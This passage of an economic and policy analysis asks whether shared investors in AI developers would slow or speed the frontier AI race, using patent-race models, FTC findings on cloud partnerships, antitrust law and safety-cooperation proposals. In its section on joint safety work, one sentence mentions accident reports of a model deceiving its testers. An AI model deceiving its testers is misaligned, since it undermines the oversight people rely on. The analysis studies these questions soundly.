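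In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. Participants had no stake in each other's success, so the experiment does not show whether a share of the leader's prize would have made those behind more careful.

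## Whether shared owners would slow the AI race or speed it up

The simplest reason to expect shared owners to slow the AI race is that an investor with equal stakes in two developers gains nothing when a customer switches from one to the other, but bears part of the cost when both train a new model to win that customer. Shared owners could also speed up the race, because the same investor would profit if the developers shared their results, and several of the largest shared owners sell the chips and computing power that developers need.

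### Paying for the same research twice

In the patent race, where the first developer to succeed takes the whole prize, joint control (λ = 1) lowers the success rate of two developers by 61%, compared with 11% at λ = 0.2. Even 0.2 is high for companies whose investors have few votes, so ordinary shareholdings would probably slow such a race only a little.

There is some evidence that part-owners avoid paying for the same work twice. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The FTC ordered all five companies to provide information, including internal documents. The report says that executives at one cloud provider agreed in a meeting that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI did not make sense when the company had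 already invested in a developer.

That restraint was partial and temporary. At least one provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. The FTC noted that by January 2025 all three cloud companies were developing their own AI models. Investing in a developer may have delayed some of these rival models, but it did not keep the investors out of the market.

A supply contract could weaken rivalry in a similar way. SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power in a deal worth $45 billion. Jing suggests that SpaceX might avoid competing directly with a customer that brings in so much revenue. Jing did not find SpaceX doing this, however, and the deal also gives Anthropic more computing power to train models.

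Cancelling a duplicate project slows the race only if the freed computing power goes to something other than the remaining project. Suppose two developers each plan to train a similar model on 100,000 chips for 100 days. A shared owner who cancels one run halves the total computing needed. If the cancelled run's chips then go to the other developer, and training speeds up in proportion, the remaining run finishes in 50 days.

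### Giving rivals a share of the prize

Some proposals for easing the AI race would spread its rewards more widely. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) sell shares around the world, including to governments that might otherwise compete with them. Bostrom writes that, on the margin, selling shares to these governments "may also reduce their willingness to engage in a risky race".

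Bostrom's claim concerns rival countries more than rival companies. He writes that, at present, the share of profits and votes that rival countries would get under the proposal is "certainly not enough" to make them abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. It could be enough if everyone came to see that racing carried an extreme risk of disaster.

National security makes the incentive weaker than a shareholding suggests. Suppose a country owns 20% of the leading US developer. If the country's own project won, it would gain the same profit the US developer would have made, plus military and political advantages worth four times that profit. If the US developer won, the country would get only 20% of the profit. It would therefore behave as if λ were 0.2/5, or 0.04, rather than 0.2.

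Bostrom takes no side on whether one AGI company would be better than several. One argument for a single company is that a frontrunner has less room to pause for safety work when others are close behind. If there are several, investors who fear that one will win everything can protect themselves by buying shares in every plausible contender. This hedging could by itself increase common ownership, but Bostrom does not claim that such investors would restrain the companies they own.

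A leading developer could also give its rivals shares in itself as part of a deal to share information and cooperate. A rival would then lose less by coming second, and the leader could spend more time on safety. The shares alone would do little, so most of the benefit would have to come from the rest of the deal. In the two-developer patent race, if one developer holds a non-voting 20% stake in the other, the shareholder's success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.63 and the other's from 0.70 to 0.68, so their combined rate falls by 6%.

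Shared ownership can slow the race only if whoever controls a developer also gains from a rival's success. The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* makes this point about promises to donate extremely large profits. In Bova and colleagues' model, such a promise calms a race if the losers value the winner's donations. The post argues that in practice the winning chief executive would choose where the money goes, so the promise would move wealth from a broad group of investors to one person.

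Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a developer that has promised to donate half its profit. If the executive picks the recipients and values a donated dollar at 60 cents, winning is worth 35% of the profit to them, with 5% coming from their shares and 30% from the donations. Without the promise, it would be worth 10%. A losing executive who dislikes the winner's causes gets nothing from the donations, and their savings earn half as much from any shares in the winner.

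The post suggests paying the money to a group that every developer agrees on in advance, such as investors in all AGI companies. Paying these investors would come close to creating common ownership by contract. According to the post, this might reduce the incentive to race but would probably violate antitrust law.

A founder who controls most of the votes in one developer and has most of their wealth in it has little reason to care that other shareholders would do well whichever company won. Shared ownership would slow the race more if founders also held diversified portfolios.

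A binding promise may also last longer than a shareholding. Bova and colleagues find that when developers' capabilities are public, firms would still want to join a donation agreement late in the race, so those that joined early have no reason to back out. But an investor can often sell its shares in the weaker developer once a leader emerges, which lowers λ when restraint matters most.

AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that slowing AI is easiest when rival developers combine with each other but not with their suppliers. Combining rivals removes the race between them, and keeping suppliers separate means that a cautious company at any stage, from making chips to training models, could delay dangerous work. The largest stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic go against this advice because they connect developers with suppliers. A chipmaker that has invested in its customers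 has less reason to refuse them chips.

### Pooling results and staff

The earlier patent race leaves out research pooling, which could reverse the slowdown. Suppose shared owners get two developers to exchange results, and this lowers the cost of research at any given speed. The table uses the same figures as the patent race to show how much the cost has to fall before the pair moves as fast as two independent developers that share nothing.

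| λ | Slowdown without pooling | Cost reduction that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 34% |
| 1 | 61% | 82% |

At a low λ, a modest gain from pooling is enough to turn a slowdown into a speed-up. Under joint control (λ = 1), the gain has to be far larger, though this depends on how much is lost by waiting. If the discount rate is 1 instead of 0.1, a 33% cost reduction is enough.

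However, developers that put little weight on each other's profits also have little reason to share valuable results. The FTC's documents suggest that contracts can produce sharing anyway. The cloud companies did not rely on shareholder votes to learn from OpenAI and Anthropic; they negotiated access as part of their investments:

- **Technical knowledge.** Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, sometimes with rights to test or sell it. In the early stages of one partnership, the provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two companies might share.
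- **Staff.** At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company. A participant called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on intellectual property and technology.
- **Model outputs.** At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, which it thought could "accelerate our development efforts".
- **Chips.** Developers tested their partners' chips and helped to design new ones. One participant estimated that this had improved the chips' performance for the price.

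This is better evidence for faster research than the remark about double-spending is for slower research, because it describes specific exchanges across several partnerships. However, the companies' documents run only to September 2024, and some describe plans rather than results. FTC staff also say they did not do a formal economic analysis.

The knowledge also moved between a developer and its investor, not between two developers with the same investor. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia now own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a similar contract could in principle let knowledge pass between the two. OpenAI would resist this, since it has said it would stop sharing confidential information with investors who are active in a competitor.

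### More money for every developer

Shared investors can also speed up the race by giving every contender more money. Suppose one of two developers will return $4 for each dollar invested and the other will return nothing, but nobody can tell which. An investor who backs only one has an even chance of losing everything, but one who splits the money evenly between them is certain to double it. Cautious investors will therefore put more into AI if they can back both.

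Bostrom notes that companies usually list their shares mainly to reach larger pools of cheaper capital. The wide shareholding that might make rivals less eager to race also gives each of them more money to spend on racing. Unlike the slowdown in the patent race, this effect doesn't require investors to vote or speak to management.

Investment by shared owners speeds up AI research only if it adds to developers' total funding. If one fund's investment in OpenAI replaces another's, OpenAI has no more money for research. Start-ups with shared investors generally raised more capital, but drug start-ups lost funding when another company with the same investor pulled ahead. AI developers have overtaken each other so often that investors have rarely had one that was clearly behind and could be dropped. If one developer gained a lasting lead, shared investors might stop funding the others.

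The cloud companies' early investments probably increased spending on computing. By January 2025, according to public reports collected by the FTC, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion, respectively, in Anthropic. In return, the developers promised to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud computing services. Some developers also received larger discounts than certain ones the cloud companies advertised.

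One company wrote in its documents that only a few developers could go beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get enough computing power to stay ahead. This suggests that supplier funding let a few developers build larger models sooner than they could have alone. It does not show that the whole industry moved faster, because some of that computing power would otherwise have gone to other developers.

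### Owners who sell the computing power

A supplier that owns shares in its customers can profit from a race that costs its fellow shareholders money. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on computing power, and the only result is that it takes customers from a rival. A shareholder with 10% of each company loses $1 billion. If that shareholder also sold the computing power at a 50% profit margin, it would earn $5 billion on the sale, for a net gain of $4 billion.

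A supplier with the same stake in both developers gains from this kind of spending whenever its profit margin is larger than its stake. Nvidia owns only a few per cent of OpenAI and of Anthropic, well below any likely margin on its chips. Unlike an ordinary common owner, it therefore gains when developers spend more in this way.

This calculation assumes that the supplier has spare capacity. When chips are scarce, the supplier could sell them to someone else at the same price, so the developer's order adds nothing to its profit. Microsoft and Amazon told investors in 2024 that they could not meet demand for AI computing. In such a shortage, a supplier's shareholdings affect who gets the chips more than how many it sells.

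Developers without such an investor may then fall behind. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing power. The FTC warned that a provider might limit access for its partner's competitors. Jing has the same concern about Nvidia but knows of no public evidence that it has favoured the companies it invests in. If suppliers did favour the developers they invest in, those developers would speed up and others would slow down. The effect on the pace of frontier development would depend on which group was ahead.

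### Building data centres early

Shared owners could also speed up the first large investment through preemption. In Zormpas and Ruble's two-firm model, the leader invests sooner because it expects its rival to wait. The model seems to fit data centres, which cost billions of dollars and take a long time to build.

The preemption model assumes that a firm cannot recover its investment, but one cloud provider told its staff that if its partner failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. The developer takes more of the risk when it commits to paying for capacity for years whether or not it uses it. Preemption is therefore a more plausible reason for developers to sign large contracts early than for suppliers to build early.

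Knowing what developers will need gives suppliers a simpler reason to build early. One cloud provider valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future demand for AI infrastructure. This knowledge would lead suppliers to build earlier even if λ were zero.

When more than two firms compete, common ownership generally delays the first entry, and at least four US companies compete near the frontier. Preemption is therefore the weakest argument that shared owners would speed up the race.

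### A developer outside the group

Shared owners can slow only the companies they influence. The illustration below adds a third, equally capable developer to the earlier patent race. This developer shares no owners with the other two, so λ applies only between the co-owned pair.

| λ between the pair | Total success rate, no outsider | Total success rate, one outsider | Outsider's chance of winning |
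|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 2.43 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1.23 | 2.34 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 2.20 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.96 | 39% |

Joint control of the pair cuts the total success rate by 19%, compared with 61% when there is no outsider. The pair slows less because delay now risks losing the prize to the outsider. If all three developers acted as one, the total would fall by 72%, so joint control of two of the three produces only about a quarter of that reduction.

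The outsider also slows slightly, from 0.81 to 0.77, because its rivals are less likely to finish soon. The outsider's response depends on the kind of competition. In the cost-cutting model, it gains customers when the pair cuts output, which makes research more valuable to it. With three identical firms, no spillovers, b = 1, γ = 2 and a − c₀ = 1, raising λ between the pair from 0 to 0.5 lowers research at each of them from 0.143 to 0.100. The outsider's research rises from 0.143 to 0.200, offsetting two thirds of the pair's combined fall.

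A slower race can be more dangerous if it favours a careless developer. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% if either co-owned developer wins and 40% if the outsider wins. With three independent developers, the overall risk is 20%. Joint control of the pair raises it to 22%, because the outsider wins more often. The pair would have to use the extra time to cut its risk to about 7% to bring the overall risk back to 20%.

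If the outsider is instead the more careful developer, its better chance of winning would reduce the risk. Shared owners may also make the pair more careful, as the models of safety effort suggest. If the outsider is less careful, shared ownership would reduce the risk only if the pair's extra care outweighed the outsider's better chance of winning.

Chinese developers are the clearest outsiders, since the investors OpenAI and Anthropic share have mostly backed American companies. They are not equal competitors, however, because they trail the frontier and some appear to learn from American models. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, a developer that copies them would have less to copy, so it might slow more than the table suggests. But an outsider that does its own research would catch up.

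### Joint safety work without joint capability work

Shared owners who worry about safety would ideally want developers to cooperate on safety while still competing on capability, or even slowing its development. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways developers could cooperate on safety: testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, exchanging methods, sharing computing power, building models for safety testing, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

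AI companies already do some of this without help from shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. That year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information. Its members have published few details of what they exchange, so outsiders cannot tell how much the sharing has improved safety.

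Some of these activities would also speed up capability research more than others. A report that a model deceived its testers reveals little about how to build a stronger one. Exchanging methods for controlling a model helps capability research more, because a developer may also use them to make its product more useful. Sharing computing power for safety tests frees each developer's own chips for training. An investor who wants only the safety benefit should start with accident reports and common tests.

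Investors could encourage this by making new funding conditional on outside testing, or by asking every developer they own to report accidents in the same format. A common owner gains more from these measures than an owner of one developer, because a test that one company pays for can prevent an accident at another. Felstead also argues that cooperation gives each developer an interest in the others' safety, which is similar to the effect of a higher λ.

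But a common owner would also gain from shared capability research, and λ applies equally to safety and capability research. To support only safety cooperation, the owner has to care about something beyond the developers' profits, such as the damage a disaster would do to the rest of its portfolio. It also has to know enough about AI research to recognise when a developer has presented a capability project as safety work.

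### What US antitrust law allows

Antitrust law makes it easier for rivals to pool research than to slow it down together, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up markets, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

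Courts usually judge research ventures under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act confirms this for qualifying ventures and can limit damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual triple damages. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as such an agreement.

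OpenAI's charter has the same problem. It promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, which means acting as if the profit weight λ were 1. Felstead suggests that OpenAI could perhaps stop competing on its own, but helping the other project would require that project's consent and so could count as an agreement.

Legal uncertainty alone may discourage cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they included only models already released, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. The FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In early 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidance, and they were still revising it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of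 Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

AI companies have since gone beyond seeking guidance and asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, also doubted the companies' sincerity. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

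These suspicions are reasonable because a joint slowdown would raise developers' profits in most of the models above, whether or not it made anyone safer. A developer's support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of concern for the public, although higher profits don't make every slowdown harmful.

The legal risk is already real. On September 18, 2026, a lawsuit, Buist v. Anthropic, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of agreeing to slow AI development, according to Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit ...* (2026). The claim is not about pressure from shared owners.

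Others think existing law leaves enough room. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers can already do more safety work together than the debate suggests. One route Felstead describes is asking the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance. Felstead also wants Congress to permit short pauses in response to specific dangers, subject to review. Enforcers have not settled the matter. A senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

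Shared ownership may not avoid the problem. A developer that slows down to please its own shareholders has made no agreement with its rival, but an investor that carried promises between the two would be helping them make one. Investors also face Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which restricts share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. It exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but an investor that used its stakes to slow a race could lose that exemption.

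The law gives shared owners more room to speed up the race than to slow it down. They can openly encourage a research venture and defend its benefits. If they want a slowdown, saying nothing is the safest approach legally, but it is also the least likely to work.

### Which conditions point which way

The table brings together the conditions discussed above. Several can hold at once, and the effects may then offset each other.

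| Condition | Likely effect on the race | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared owners have few votes and developers don't need their money | Little change | λ stays close to zero |
| One developer will take the whole prize, shared owners have influence over all contenders, and nobody pools research | Slower | Each developer counts its rivals' losses |
| The same, but with a capable outsider | Slightly slower, and the outsider is more likely to win | The co-owned developers hold back and the outsider does not |
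| Co-owned developers exchange results or staff | Faster if the savings are large enough | At λ = 0.2, a 12% cut in research costs offsets the slowdown |
| A shared owner cancels a duplicate training run | Slower, or faster if the chips go to the other developer | The effect depends on what happens to the spare computing power |
| Investors back every contender while no one has a clear lead | Faster | Diversification attracts more capital |
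| One developer gains a lasting lead | Fewer contenders, with an uncertain effect on the leader | Shared investors may stop funding the others |
| A shared owner sells computing power and has capacity to spare | Faster | It profits from spending that its fellow shareholders would avoid |
| A shared owner sells computing power but chips are scarce | Faster for the developers it owns, slower for outsiders | It may choose who gets the chips |
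| Two developers face one large investment that they cannot reverse | First investment sooner, second later | The leader expects a longer monopoly |
| Owners arrange a joint pause | Slower while it lasts | Courts may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
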